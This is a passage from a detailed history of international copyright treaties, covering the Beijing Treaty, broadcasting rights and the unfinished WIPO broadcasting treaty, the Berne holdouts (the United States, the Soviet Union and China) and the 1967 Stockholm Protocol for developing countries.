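Managing IP's *WIPO Audiovisual Treaty* (2012), a guide for copyright lawyers, identifies the transfer of rights as the main obstacle to the treaty. In much of Europe, actors held rights in their performances, but in the United States those rights passed to the producer. Film companies argued that they could not raise money for a film unless they controlled all the rights in it. The American government did not want a treaty to weaken that system.

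The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances resolved this by letting the two systems coexist. Under Article 12, a state may leave the exclusive rights with actors, or provide that an actor who agrees to appear in a film transfers them to the producer unless their contract says otherwise. The treaty sets a minimum term of fifty years. According to WIPO's *The Beijing Treaty*, delegates adopted the treaty on 24 June 2012, and it entered into force on 28 April 2020.

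### Are narrow treaties faster?

The Phonograms Convention took effect about eighteen months after its adoption, compared with two years and seven months for the Rome Convention. The Beijing Treaty took almost eight years, but it needed thirty ratifications, while the others needed five or six. Its delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that narrow treaties move faster. It would be fairer to compare how long each treaty took to reach thirty ratifications.

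| Treaty | Who it protects | Adopted | In force | Ratifications needed | Time to reach thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Convention | Performers, record producers, broadcasters | October 1961 | May 1964 | 6 | 25 years |
| Phonograms Convention | Record producers | October 1971 | April 1973 | 5 | About 7 years |
| Beijing Treaty | Screen performers | June 2012 | April 2020 | 30 | About 7½ years |

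On this measure, both narrow treaties were more than three times as fast as the broad one. The comparison with the Beijing Treaty is rough, because the United Nations had nearly twice as many members in 2012 as in 1961. Comparing the Rome and Phonograms Conventions is more reliable, because for several years governments could choose between them. From October 1971 to the end of 1978, about thirty states joined the Phonograms Convention, while the Rome Convention grew only from 12 parties to 21. Japan joined the Phonograms Convention in 1978 and the Rome Convention in 1989.

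France shows one reason for the difference. It had no statute on related rights until 1985, so it was not ready to join the Rome Convention. But it was among the first parties to the Phonograms Convention, which allowed states to rely on other kinds of law. The Rome Convention's requirement that members belong to a copyright treaty cannot explain why France and Japan joined late, since both had long belonged to the Berne Union.

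The Phonograms Convention also had weaker opponents. The Rome Convention made broadcasters pay for playing records, and composers feared that these payments would reduce their own royalties. The Phonograms Convention mainly hurt pirates, and no government represented their interests.

The Beijing Treaty's history suggests that opposition slows a treaty more than the number of groups it covers. The proposal covered only screen performers, but the dispute over film producers' rights delayed it from 1996 to 2012. Even after the compromise, many governments were slow to ratify. Yang, in *Beijing treaty on audiovisual performances ratified*, reports that 72 states had signed by April 2014, when China became only the third to ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* lists Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria among the states that signed in 2012 or 2013 but have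 not ratified.

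## Broadcasting: a quick rule in 1928 and a treaty still unfinished in 2026

States dealt with radio faster than with photography or recorded music. Regular broadcasts began in about 1920, and in 1928 the members of the Berne Union gave authors a right over the broadcasting of their works. Since 1997, broadcasters have sought a treaty of their own that would give them new protection against the theft of their transmissions, but governments have still not agreed on one.

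### Article 11bis of the Rome Act

In November 1920 the station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast the results of the American presidential election, a broadcast that many historians treat as the start of regular radio. In June 1928 the Rome conference added Article 11bis to the Berne Convention, giving authors the exclusive right to authorise the broadcasting of their works. This was both the Convention's first mention of radio and its first binding duty on radio, and it took eight years. Photography had taken 47 years to be mentioned and 69 to be covered by a binding duty, and mechanical music had taken nine and 31.

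The second paragraph of Article 11bis let each state set the conditions under which authors exercised the right. Those conditions applied only in that state, and they could not remove the author's moral rights or the right to equitable payment.

Suppose a Belgian composer refused to let a Danish station play her songs. If Denmark had no compulsory licence, the station could not broadcast them. If it had one, the station could play them for a fee, which a Danish authority would set if the two sides could not agree. A station in the Netherlands could not rely on the Danish licence.

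This clause made agreement easier because many governments owned or licensed their radio stations and regarded them as a public service. Australia and New Zealand, among others, wanted power to step in if authors refused permission or charged too much. Governments that preferred an unqualified right could enact one at home, and neither side had to accept the other's law. The members had adopted a similar clause for recorded music in 1908, but it did not guarantee payment.

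Radio also fitted an existing legal idea, since many laws already gave authors control over public performance and a broadcast resembled a performance to a larger audience. In 1923 a federal court in New Jersey held that a department store's radio station had performed a song publicly for profit by broadcasting it.

The timing was partly luck, because the Rome conference would have met before regular radio existed if it had kept to its schedule.

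The Brussels conference of 1948 extended the article to television, to relays by other organisations and to loudspeakers in public places. Authors still lack full protection, because the 1971 text lets a state replace their consent with a payment.

### The Satellites Convention

Article 11bis protects authors, whereas the Rome Convention of 1961 gave broadcasters rights over the wireless rebroadcasting and the recording of their programmes. Satellites soon created a new problem, because a third party could intercept a programme that a station was sending by satellite to a partner overseas. The Satellites Convention, adopted in Brussels on 21 May 1974, requires each member state to take adequate measures against the distribution of such signals by anyone for whom they were not intended (Article 2). A state can use criminal law, telecommunications rules or private rights to do this. The duty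 does not cover signals that the public receives directly from the satellite (Article 3). The convention took effect in August 1979.

### A treaty about signals

Suppose a Philippine station broadcasts a basketball game live, and a website abroad captures the transmission and streams it to paying customers. The game itself is not a copyright work. The Rome Convention does not help the station either, even if both countries have joined it, because its rule on rebroadcasting covers only wireless transmission.

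Broadcasters asked for a treaty to close gaps of this kind. Preparations began at a symposium in Manila in 1997, according to the introduction to the draft treaty that WIPO (2026) published in March. The subject has been on the agenda of WIPO's Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) since it began work in 1998. The SCCR prepares copyright treaties but cannot adopt them. It can recommend that WIPO's General Assembly, in which all member states meet, call a diplomatic conference to negotiate and adopt the final text.

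In 2006 the committee recommended a conference for July 2007. The General Assembly instead ordered two special sessions to settle the open questions. It also limited the treaty to protecting broadcasters and cable companies "in the traditional sense" and required a "signal-based approach", according to *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48*, a briefing by the Centre on Knowledge Governance. The 2007 mandate allowed a conference only after agreement on the treaty's objectives, specific scope and object of protection. The second special session ended in June 2007 without that agreement. In a 2008 paper published by WIPO, the committee's chair was looking for "a way out of the impasse".

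A signal is the electronic carrier that brings a programme to the audience. A signal-based treaty requires states to stop theft of the signal and leaves the programme to copyright law. The briefing cites the Satellites Convention as the model and contrasts it with the Rome Convention, which grants broadcasters exclusive rights.

The 2026 draft combines the two approaches. Articles 6 to 9 give broadcasters rights over the retransmission and recording of their signals, over signals that carry stored programmes, and over feeds the public does not receive, such as those from a stadium to a studio. Article 10 lets a state use other laws instead, including unfair competition law and criminal penalties.

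### Recordings of the signal

Most of the conflict concerns Article 7, which would give a broadcaster the exclusive right to authorise the fixation, or recording, of its signal. Article 8 would also give it a right to prohibit unauthorised retransmission or recording of the signals used for its catch-up and preview services. That right would last for a "reasonably short period" before or after the scheduled broadcast.

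In 2024 the chair reported a common understanding that the treaty should not cover "post-fixation" activities, meaning uses of a programme after someone has recorded it. Delegates disagree about whether Articles 7 and 8 respect that limit. The notes to the draft say that Article 7 does, because the signal is still live when it is recorded, and that the right does not extend to anything a third party later does with the recording. But the United States calls both provisions post-fixation articles.

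The dispute affects libraries. Suppose a television station broadcasts a film whose copyright has expired, and a library records the broadcast for its archive. Copyright law does not stop the library, but Article 7 would require the station's permission unless national law contained an exception, because Article 3(5) protects the signal whether or not copyright covers the programme. Article 11 would allow an exception for archives but would not require one. Critics want to make the exceptions compulsory, so that a use permitted by copyright law never needs a broadcaster's consent.

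Broadcasters' supporters reply that recording is often the first step in piracy. A treaty limited to live retransmission would not cover a pirate who records a match and puts it online an hour later. By the draft's own account, Article 7 has a similar weakness. If one person records a broadcast and another puts it online, the broadcaster has a claim under the treaty only against the person who recorded it, and may have to ask a court to order the uploader to identify that person.

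### Broadcasting over the internet

The negotiators have also changed their approach to webcasting, the transmission of scheduled programmes only over the internet. In 2002 the United States proposed that the treaty cover webcasters, but the proposal won little support, and the 2006 mandate confined the treaty to traditional broadcasters. In July 2014 the chair's table of the transmissions under discussion left out those originating on the internet, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Copyright Committee New Broadcasting Treaty Texts Show Narrowing of Scope* (2014).

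A 2022 draft of the treaty expressly excluded companies that broadcast only over computer networks. The drafters dropped the exclusion from the next version because they thought it would leave too many broadcasts unprotected. In 2024 several states said they could not immediately protect such companies, so the drafters added Article 3(6), which lets a state opt out of protecting them.

The African Group, which negotiates for the African states, wants the opposite default, under which a state would protect internet-only broadcasters only if it opted in. It also fears that the definition of a broadcaster could include online platforms that occasionally stream live sport. The draft defines a broadcaster as a legal entity with editorial responsibility for a "linear programme-flow", meaning programmes in a scheduled order. YouTube and Amazon Prime are mainly on-demand services but often show some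 scheduled programmes, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's briefing.

### The negotiations in 2026

The committee held its 48th session (SCCR 48) in Geneva from 18 to 22 May 2026. In WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026), Peter Lábody of Hungary identified three groups of articles that delegates had to settle before they could agree to call a conference.

| Articles | Subject | Main disagreement |
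|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8, with 11 | Recording, stored programmes and exceptions | Whether to keep the rights, and whether to make exceptions compulsory |
| 10, with 5 | Alternatives to exclusive rights, and national treatment | Whether a state may give foreign broadcasters only the protection that their home state gives in return |
| 3(6) | Internet-only broadcasters | Whether states should opt out or opt in |

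The talks had moved backwards on webcasting. At the previous session, in December 2025, the chair had placed Article 3 among the provisions that had support in principle and needed only technical changes, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026).

The United States had repeatedly asked the drafters to remove the articles on recording and stored programmes. "We cannot support their inclusion," its delegation said in May, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*. It proposed a treaty with only one exclusive right, over simultaneous retransmission of scheduled broadcasts. Canada also said the post-fixation articles could not win consensus. The United Kingdom wanted a wider treaty that covered catch-up and other on-demand services.

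The African Group made its support conditional on another negotiation in the same committee, over an international instrument on limitations and exceptions for libraries, archives, education, research and people with disabilities. South Africa, speaking for the group, said that the two processes "should advance in tandem". Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), a session report by an advocacy group critical of the draft, describes this as a condition for sending the broadcasting treaty to a diplomatic conference. It also reports that Brazil proposed removing broadcasting from the agenda if the committee again failed to agree on a conference, partly to make time for artificial intelligence.

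In July the General Assembly told the committee to continue its work on all ongoing issues, as *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es* reports. The European Union wanted to move towards a conference. The United States said that "much work remains" on broadcasting and opposed negotiating any binding treaty on exceptions.

The committee scheduled its next session, SCCR 49, for 30 November to 4 December 2026. The chair was to bring a revised draft and a separate paper with options on the three groups of articles. Neither WIPO nor the organisations that follow the committee appear to have reported a result by 5 December. Even if the committee recommended a conference, the treaty would remain unfinished in 2026, because the General Assembly would still have to call one.

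### Why the broadcasters' treaty stalled

The committee works by consensus, so a determined minority can prevent it from recommending a conference. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's briefing, delegates at WIPO's last two diplomatic conferences also needed consensus to change the text they started with. If the same rule applied to broadcasting, a government that disliked Article 7 could not count on removing it at the conference, so it would have good reason to oppose holding one while the article remained in the draft.

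But the same committee prepared the Beijing Treaty of 2012 and the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, so requiring consensus does not always prevent agreement. A majority vote on broadcasting might also have achieved little, since pirates could operate from states that did not join the treaty. The supporters could instead use Article 22 of the Rome Convention, which lets its parties agree on more extensive rights among themselves, but they have not used it to make a worldwide broadcasting treaty.

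The link to exceptions explains less of the delay. The talks had already failed in 2007, five years before the General Assembly told the committee to work towards an instrument on exceptions. The American objection to Articles 7 and 8 would remain even if the African Group dropped its condition. The link could become the main obstacle if delegates settled the broadcasting text, because the United States and the European Union oppose a binding treaty on exceptions. Compromise may be possible, because the African Group's written proposal leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a model law or a recommendation, and the European Union is willing to discuss a non-binding one.

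Technical change has had a larger effect. When the talks began in 1997, few people watched television over the internet. Broadcasters now routinely offer streaming and catch-up services, so the mandate's phrase "in the traditional sense" has become harder to apply. The drafters have had to revise the definition of a broadcaster and decide how to treat stored programmes. But the argument over recording is older than streaming. The Rome Convention gave broadcasters a recording right in 1961, and viewers were using video recorders in the 1970s.

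The main obstacle is that governments disagree about whether the treaty should do more than stop live piracy. Because decisions are made by consensus, this disagreement can block a conference, and new technology has given governments more to disagree about. Flexible wording has not solved the problem as it did in 1928. Article 10 of the draft gives a state a wide choice of laws, and its notes allow payment in place of an exclusive right. But Article 10(3) requires effective means of preventing the acts that Articles 6 to 9 cover, including unauthorised recording, so a government that objects to controls on recording cannot avoid them by choosing another kind of law.

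Knowledge Ecology International, which opposes the recording right, argued in *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026) that broadcasters could have had a treaty against signal theft more than twenty years ago if they had given up rights over recorded programmes. The American proposal for a single right would test that claim. It would remove Articles 7 and 8, but the United Kingdom and other supporters of a broader treaty would have to accept much less than they want. The African Group could still insist on progress with exceptions. The delegate of the Philippines, which hosted the 1997 symposium, told the committee in December 2025 that "twenty-eight years is long enough", according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH presses WIPO to finalize long-delayed Broadcasting Treaty* (2026).

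## States that stayed outside the Berne Convention: the United States, the Soviet Union and China

Berne Union members made their first rules on photography, recorded music and radio without the United States, the Soviet Union or China. All three were holdouts, states that stay outside a treaty even though their participation matters to it. The United States joined in 1989, 103 years after the first signatures, followed by China in 1992 and Russia in 1995.

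### A country that imported its books

Foreign authors had no rights under US copyright law from the first American copyright statute of 1790 until 1891. Nimmer (1992), in *Nation, Duration, Violation, Harmonization*, attributes this to economics. Americans read many more foreign books than foreigners read American ones, so paying foreign authors would have cost the country far more than its own authors could earn abroad.

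Printers had their own reasons to oppose a treaty. When the Swiss government invited the United States to the 1884 conference, the United States replied without enthusiasm. According to WIPO's centenary volume, it pointed out that papermakers, typefounders, printers and bookbinders, as well as authors, had a stake in books. The United States sent only an observer to the 1886 conference.

Congress gave foreigners some rights in the Chace Act of 1891, but only if their own countries protected Americans and their works met a condition that became known as the manufacturing clause. A book qualified for copyright only if it was "printed from type set within the limits of the United States". Similar conditions applied to photographs and lithographs. A British novelist had to have an American edition ready by the day the book came out in London, or anyone in the United States could reprint it. Barbara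 Ringer, who later headed the US Copyright Office, wrote that the clause made the new rights "illusory".

Congress loosened the clause slowly. By 1914 it applied only to books in English, which still covered nearly everything British publishers wanted to sell. An amendment of 1919, described in Digital Law Online's *Copyright Law and Practice*, gave English-language books published abroad four months of temporary protection if the owner registered and deposited them within 60 days. In 1982 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to keep a narrower version of the clause, which expired in July 1986.

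The other obstacle was that American law required a copyright notice on every published copy, and a publisher who left it out could lose the copyright. The Berne Union banned such formalities for foreign works in 1908, but Congress kept them in its new copyright statute of 1909. The Senate approved the Berne Convention on 19 April 1935 but withdrew its approval two days later. Nimmer explains that the senators had not considered that American law would have to change.

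### The back door to Berne

American publishers could get much of the benefit of the Convention without the United States joining it. Since 1886 it has protected works first published in a member state even if their authors come from outside the Union, although at first it gave the rights to the publisher. A New York firm could therefore publish a novel in Toronto and New York on the same day and claim protection in France. A French publisher who wanted copyright in the United States still had to satisfy American law.

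Lawyers called simultaneous publication in a Berne country the back door to Berne. A small release might be enough. *Simultaneous publication* (Patry, 2007) describes American publishers putting out "a few copies" in Canada or the United Kingdom.

Simultaneous publication in a Berne country became less dependable when a lot of money was at stake. *The Senate Report on the Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1988) explains that only large companies could afford a real release in a second country, and that they might have to prove that release years later in a foreign court. The Brussels Act of 1948 allowed thirty days between the two publications, but Canada had not accepted that Act and might insist on a shorter interval. In the 1980s an American film studio sued in Thailand over unauthorised use of *The Sting* and *Earthquake*, which it had released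 simultaneously in Canada and the United States to gain Berne protection. The Thai court held that the Canadian release did not count as publication under Canadian rules.

### Retaliation under the 1914 Protocol

British authors had to print their books in America to get copyright there. A government paper, *The Copyright Act, 1911*, set out the British complaint that American books could obtain copyright throughout the Union merely by appearing first or simultaneously in a country such as Britain or Canada. Britain proposed an additional protocol, and eighteen states signed it in Berne on 20 March 1914.

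Under the Protocol, if a country outside the Union failed to protect a member's authors "in an adequate manner", that member could restrict the protection it gave to that country's citizens, unless they lived in a Union country. Britain could therefore have refused copyright to an American novelist who lived in Boston and published in London, but not to one who lived in London. A member that used the power had to notify the Swiss government and could not take away rights that authors had already acquired. The power survives in revised form in Article 6 of the 1971 text.

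Members hardly used the Protocol. A 1978 WIPO guide, which Nimmer quotes, states that "diplomatic niceties" had prevented every government from using it. Canada may be an exception. Bannerman, in *We Are All Developing Countries*, finds that the Canadian copyright act of 1924 contained provisions meant to retaliate for the manufacturing clause, and BIRPI's collection of the texts shows that the Protocol became binding on Canada on 1 January 1924. But the United States had just agreed to protect Canadian works under a separate arrangement, which gave Canada a reason not to go further. The manufacturing clause remained in force for 72 years after the Protocol was signed.

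### The Universal Copyright Convention

The members also tried persuasion, and in 1928 the Rome conference passed a resolution, suggested by Brazil and France, in favour of a general agreement to unite the Berne Convention with a copyright treaty among the American republics. The Second World War interrupted this work. In 1947 the United States revived the idea at Unesco, the new United Nations body for education, science and culture. This forum shift let the United States help write a treaty instead of applying to join one that others had written.

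Governments adopted the Universal Copyright Convention in Geneva on 6 September 1952. According to *The House Report on the Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (House Judiciary Committee, 1988), its drafters aimed to require as few changes to American law as possible. The convention's text, reproduced in *Universal Copyright Convention* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1957), shows that they came close to achieving this.

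| | Berne Convention, 1948 text | American law in 1952 | Universal Copyright Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalities for foreign works | None allowed | Notice and registration; American printing for books in English | A notice on every copy satisfies them all |
| Usual term | Author's life plus 50 years | 28 years from publication, renewable for another 28 | At least life plus 25 years, or 25 years from publication in states that already counted that way |
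| Moral rights | Required | None in the copyright statute | Not mentioned |

The notice consisted of the symbol ©, the owner's name and the year of first publication. Under Article III, a foreign work that carried it from first publication met every local condition of copyright, including local printing. The United States could still impose its formalities on American authors and on books first published in America.

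In 1950, a London publisher had to have a new novel printed in the United States to secure the full American copyright term. By 1960, Britain and the United States had both joined the Universal Copyright Convention, and the © notice in the London edition was enough to secure the first 28 years. The owner still had to renew the copyright for the second 28 years, because Article III(5) of the convention let a state keep its formalities for any later term.

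The Convention needed twelve ratifications, four of them from states outside the Berne Union, so Berne members could not bring it into force alone. It took effect on 16 September 1955, with the United States among the first parties.

### The safeguard clause

The Universal Copyright Convention had lighter requirements than the Berne Convention, which might have tempted Berne members to leave. To prevent this, a committee of the Berne Union spent several years preparing what became Article XVII of the Universal Copyright Convention and a declaration attached to it. Under the declaration, the Berne Convention alone governs works that originate in the Union when they are used in other Berne countries. If a country leaves the Union after 1 January 1951, Berne members do not have to protect its works under the Universal Copyright Convention.

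If Italy had left the Union in 1960 and relied on the lighter treaty, French publishers could have reprinted Italian novels without paying, unless French law or a separate treaty protected those novels. Italy would still have had to protect French books, according to the House report. Leaving would have harmed a country that exported many books much more than one that exported almost none. In 1971, the members relaxed the clause for developing countries.

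Arpad Bogsch, who was WIPO's director general when he wrote its centenary history, called the second treaty "a great setback for the Berne Union". He argued that the Union could probably have brought in the United States if the 1948 Brussels conference had offered to negotiate. The leading Berne countries had refused to accept a shorter term and looser rules on formalities in their own treaty, but then accepted both at Unesco.

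Bogsch ran the organisation that competed with Unesco over copyright, so his regret is not surprising. His criticism is partly fair, but a concession inside the Berne Convention would have needed unanimous consent. It would also have lowered the minimum standard among existing members, unless the drafters limited it to new ones. The separate treaty kept the lower standard from applying between Berne members.

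### From importer to exporter

The United States still imported more copyright material than it exported at the time of the Second World War, but it gradually became the world's largest exporter. American publishers and film studios could get protection abroad through the Universal Copyright Convention, or through the Berne Convention by publishing simultaneously in a member country. This served them well enough for about thirty years.

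American law moved closer to Berne in the meantime. The Copyright Act of 1976 adopted the term of life plus fifty years and let copyright owners correct a missing notice. WIPO then proposed a protocol that would have let the United States join while temporarily keeping its remaining formalities. A group of consultants endorsed the idea in 1978, but WIPO dropped it a few years later, after American officials said that Congress might well change the law instead.

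By the mid-1980s, piracy abroad had become a trade issue. The United States had no copyright relations with 24 Berne members, including Egypt and Turkey. The Senate report put the American surplus in copyright trade at more than $1.5 billion for 1987. It also cited an official estimate that weak protection of intellectual property had cost American companies between $43 billion and $61 billion in 1986. That estimate explains why industry was interested, but it included patents and trade marks, so it does not measure how much American companies could recover through the Berne Convention.

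Staying outside the Berne Convention also put American negotiators in an awkward position. When they pressed Singapore and South Korea for stronger copyright laws, officials there asked why the United States had not joined Berne. South Korea then joined the Universal Copyright Convention instead of Berne. Thai officials complained that the Americans got Berne protection through the back door while telling others to meet its standards. The Reagan administration wanted a code on intellectual property in the world trade talks then under way, and the Senate committee thought the United States could hardly demand Berne-level rules from outside the Berne Union. Reagan also linked Berne membership to the trade talks when he signed the implementing act (Reagan Library, 1988).

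Another motive for joining Berne was to gain influence over the rules. The United States left Unesco in 1984 and lost its vote in the body that set the programme of Unesco's copyright division. The House committee did not overstate this loss, because the United States remained a party to the Universal Copyright Convention and kept its seat on the committee that supervised it. But Americans could only observe at Berne conferences. Writing about the 1967 Stockholm conference, Ringer described the large American delegation as outsiders "with no real influence upon the outcome". Membership would give the United States a vote and, as the Senate committee noted, the power to block any revision that harmed American interests.

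### The minimal act of 1988

Congress decided to make only the changes that the Convention clearly required. In November 1987, five members of the House committee went to Geneva and Paris to ask foreign experts what those changes were. The experts agreed that the United States could join without major changes to its law.

Moral rights, which Article 6bis of the Convention requires members to protect, caused the sharpest dispute. Magazine publishers feared that writers would use these rights against editors, and film producers wanted to keep the final say over their films. On the other side, Steven Spielberg and George Lucas asked for stronger rights for film-makers.

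Congress left the law as it was. In section 2 of the act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988*, Congress declared that the amended law satisfies the country's obligations and that joining creates "no further rights or interests". The Senate committee argued that authors already had equivalent protection under copyright, trade-mark, defamation and unfair competition law. Bogsch had written in June 1987 that no change was necessary.

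This was a generous reading of Article 6bis. The Senate report acknowledged that American courts had rejected moral rights claims, and Bogsch had publicly said he hoped the United States would join a year before he gave his opinion. An author who disagrees cannot test the reading directly, because section 3 of the act bars lawsuits based on the Convention.

Congress had to concede more on formalities. It made the copyright notice optional. The Senate committee also wanted to abolish the rule that owners must register a work before suing, because it thought the rule left authors with a right but no remedy. The Copyright Office replied that registration was only a matter of court procedure and that abolishing the rule would damage the register. In the final act, Congress lifted the requirement for works from other Berne countries but kept it for American ones.

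The House passed the bill by 420 votes to 0 and the Senate by 90 to 0. According to Nimmer, only five senators were present when the Senate approved the Convention itself. The United States became a member on 1 March 1989. In 1990 Congress gave some visual artists limited moral rights and extended copyright to buildings, after doing as little as possible on both subjects in 1988.

### The Soviet Union, Russia and China

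In May 1973 the Soviet Union joined the Universal Copyright Convention, which was less demanding than the Berne Convention. Soviet publishers had until then been free to translate foreign books without permission. On joining, the country gave up that freedom and lengthened its term of protection from 15 to 25 years after the author's death, half of what Berne would have required. Works already free to use in the Soviet Union stayed free. In a 1990 trade agreement with the United States, the Soviet government promised to join the Berne Convention, but the country dissolved before doing so. Russia joined on 13 March 1995.

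China had no copyright statute until 1990. The American trade representative complained that the new law's technical requirements left foreigners with "effectively no copyright protection". Nimmer noted that the statute closely resembled the American law of 1891. In 1991 the United States opened a trade investigation and threatened tariffs on Chinese goods. The two governments settled in January 1992, and China agreed to join the Berne Convention. It became a member on 15 October and joined the Universal Copyright Convention two weeks later.

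The threat probably affected when China joined the Berne Convention more than whether it joined. The Senate report had already noted "strong signals" in 1988 that China was considering membership. But China was still mainly an importer of copyright works, as the United States had been in 1891, and it joined two years after its first copyright statute, while the United States had taken almost two centuries.

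### What brought them in

American interests led the United States to join the Berne Convention, but only after a delay of about forty years. The country was a growing exporter by the 1950s, but it did not need the Convention while it had easier ways to protect its works abroad. It joined when those methods began to fail and when it wanted other countries to accept stricter rules. Pressure from other states had achieved little. The 1914 Protocol threatened only American authors' foreign sales, which were few at the time, and did not affect the printers who wanted the manufacturing clause.

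The Soviet Union took two decades to accept the lower standard of the 1952 Universal Copyright Convention, but the United States accepted it quickly. The United States then waited more than thirty years to join Berne, and the Convention may have lengthened that delay by making membership less urgent. Yet the Convention removed the manufacturing clause for foreign books that carried the © notice, after every earlier attempt to remove it for foreign books had failed. Without the Convention, Congress might have continued with bilateral deals. When the United States joined Berne, the members kept the written standard but accepted a very undemanding interpretation of one part of it.

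US pressure worked on China because the United States was a large market for Chinese exports and could threaten trade penalties on goods unrelated to copyright. No Berne member had comparable power over the United States.

### What the Union lost, and what it may have gained

Staying outside the Berne Convention let the United States deny foreign authors protection, and they bore most of the harm. Before 1891 they had no legal right to payment for American editions of their work, and for decades afterwards those who wrote in English could lose their American copyright if they did not have their work printed in the United States in time.

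The United States' absence also nearly led Canada to leave the Union. Canadian printers had to respect foreign copyrights while their American competitors did not. In 1889 the Canadian parliament unanimously passed an act that required local printing and allowed compulsory licences, and asked to leave the Convention. Britain, which controlled Canada's foreign affairs, refused to allow either the act or the withdrawal. Without British control, Canada would probably have left. Bannerman quotes Henry Bergne, one of the British negotiators of 1886, who feared that Canada would be the first to "raise a hand to destroy the Union".

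The effort to include the United States later produced a second copyright treaty, which overlapped with Berne and was run by a different organisation. Countries that disliked Berne's standards now had an alternative, and in the late 1960s developing countries threatened to leave Berne to gain bargaining power.

But the Union kept growing without the United States, from ten signatories to 77 members in 1988, and may have set higher standards because the United States was absent. Its members banned formalities in 1908 and adopted moral rights in 1928. American law conflicted with the ban and did not recognise moral rights, and since both decisions required unanimity, the United States could have vetoed either as a member.

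## Developing countries and access to works, from Stockholm to Marrakesh

In the 1960s, newly independent states asked for cheaper ways to translate and reprint foreign books, mainly for education. A 1967 conference in Stockholm gave them most of what they wanted in a protocol to the Berne Convention, but Britain and other book-exporting countries refused to accept it. A 1971 conference in Paris replaced the protocol with stricter terms that few states have used. In 2013 governments adopted a treaty on copyright exceptions, but only for people who cannot read ordinary print.

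### New members that imported their books

The 1886 Convention let members extend it to their colonies, so many African and Asian countries belonged to the Berne Union before independence. More than a hundred countries became independent between 1943 and 1980, including 44 in the 1960s, according to Johnson's *Timeline of the Origins of the 1967 Stockholm Protocol for developing countries*, written for Knowledge Ecology International (KEI). Ricketson notes that Benin, Cameroon, Mali and both Congos chose to remain members, while the Ivory Coast joined as a new member in 1961. By 1967, 26 of the Union's 58 members were developing countries.

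*International Copyright and the Needs of Developing Countries*, a law review article by Olian (1974), sets out developing countries' case in detail. In some of these countries, translations of foreign works made up as much as 95 per cent of new books. Most were imports, which used up scarce foreign currency. India's education minister, M. C. Chagla, complained in 1963 that many foreign books were not printed in India. The same year, a meeting in Brazzaville on copyright in Africa concluded that the existing treaties served "the needs of countries which are exporters of intellectual works".

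Both main copyright treaties already made some allowance for translations, but neither helped developing countries much. Under the Berne Convention's old reservation, a publisher had to wait ten years before translating a book freely, by which time a science textbook was usually out of date. The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952 allowed a compulsory licence after seven years, but the procedure was so cumbersome that nobody had obtained one by 1974.

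Olian thought developing countries should keep copyright, because local publishers would have little reason to pay local authors if they could copy foreign books for free, as American writers had found before 1891. Olian recommended quick licences at royalties that local publishers could afford.

### The Stockholm Protocol

The Stockholm conference attached a Protocol Regarding Developing Countries to the revised Convention. Its text, in KEI's *1967 Stockholm Revision of the Berne Convention Protocol Regarding Developing Countries*, let a developing country do any of the following:

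- Protect most works for 25 years after the author's death instead of fifty, and photographs for ten years instead of 25.
- License a translation into a local language if the owner had not published one in the country within three years, and end the translation right entirely after ten years without a translation.
- License a reprint for "educational or cultural purposes" if the owner had not published the work in the country within three years.
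- Limit authors' control over the public playing of broadcasts to profit-making uses.
- Restrict copyright "exclusively for teaching, study and research in all fields of education", provided that authors were paid at local rates.

A country could use these options for ten years, and then keep them until it accepted the next revision of the Convention.

The final option, which went furthest, would have allowed India to let a university press reprint a new physics textbook from London immediately, without the publisher's permission. The press would have owed only what an Indian author would receive, and Indian currency controls could have delayed the payment. The press could also have exported copies to other countries that had chosen the same option and allowed the imports.

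In return, the Stockholm Act offered authors stronger rights, including a general right of reproduction and longer-lasting moral rights. A state that accepted the Act's copyright articles also had to accept the Protocol.

Any delegation could have blocked the Protocol under the unanimity rule, but none voted against it. Olian cites a writer of the time who explained that governments thought it unwise to oppose the African and Asian countries openly. They could vote for the text and then decline to ratify it.

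### Why Stockholm's copyright articles never took effect

Britain did not sign the revised Convention. In November 1968 a trade minister, Edmund Dell, told the House of Commons that the government had "no present intention of accepting this Protocol" or the copyright articles that went with it (Hansard, 1968). Canada and Australia also declined to sign at Stockholm.

British publishers first estimated that the Protocol would cost them £10 million to £12 million a year. Olian considers this figure too high and cites a later estimate of £4 million to £6 million for British authors. Opponents also objected that phrases such as "educational or cultural purposes" could cover almost any book. They thought it unfair to make authors and publishers pay for foreign aid.

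The Protocol gave developed countries no strong reason to accept it. A developed country that stayed with the 1948 text could keep its works outside the Protocol. If Britain did so, Senegal could ratify the whole Stockholm Act and still have no right under it to reprint a British textbook on the new terms. The Act's stronger rights for authors were supposed to attract developed countries, but Barbara Ringer, the American copyright official, found "precious little" in them to persuade existing members to join.

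The copyright articles needed five ratifications from members of the Union to take effect. BIRPI (1968), the Union's secretariat, announced Senegal's ratification of the whole Act that September. A list kept by its successor, WIPO, shows that Pakistan and Romania followed in 1969. Several members disputed the validity of East Germany's accession, and even counting it, the total was only four. Chad and Mauritania also accepted the whole Act, but they did not count towards the five because they were joining from outside the Union.

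Most developing members did not ratify either. Among the existing members, only Senegal and Pakistan accepted the whole Act and announced that they would use the Protocol. Olian argues that the Protocol offered developing countries little, because shorter copyright terms made no difference to the price of recent textbooks and the procedure for translation licences was almost as slow as before. This argument applies less well to the broad exception for education, which did not require the user to contact the copyright owner.

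The Stockholm Act's administrative articles did take effect, in 1970, because states could accept them without the copyright articles, as Britain did in February 1969. The copyright articles could no longer take effect after October 1974, when the Paris Act's copyright articles came into force and closed the earlier Acts to new ratifications.

### The Paris settlement and the four-country clause

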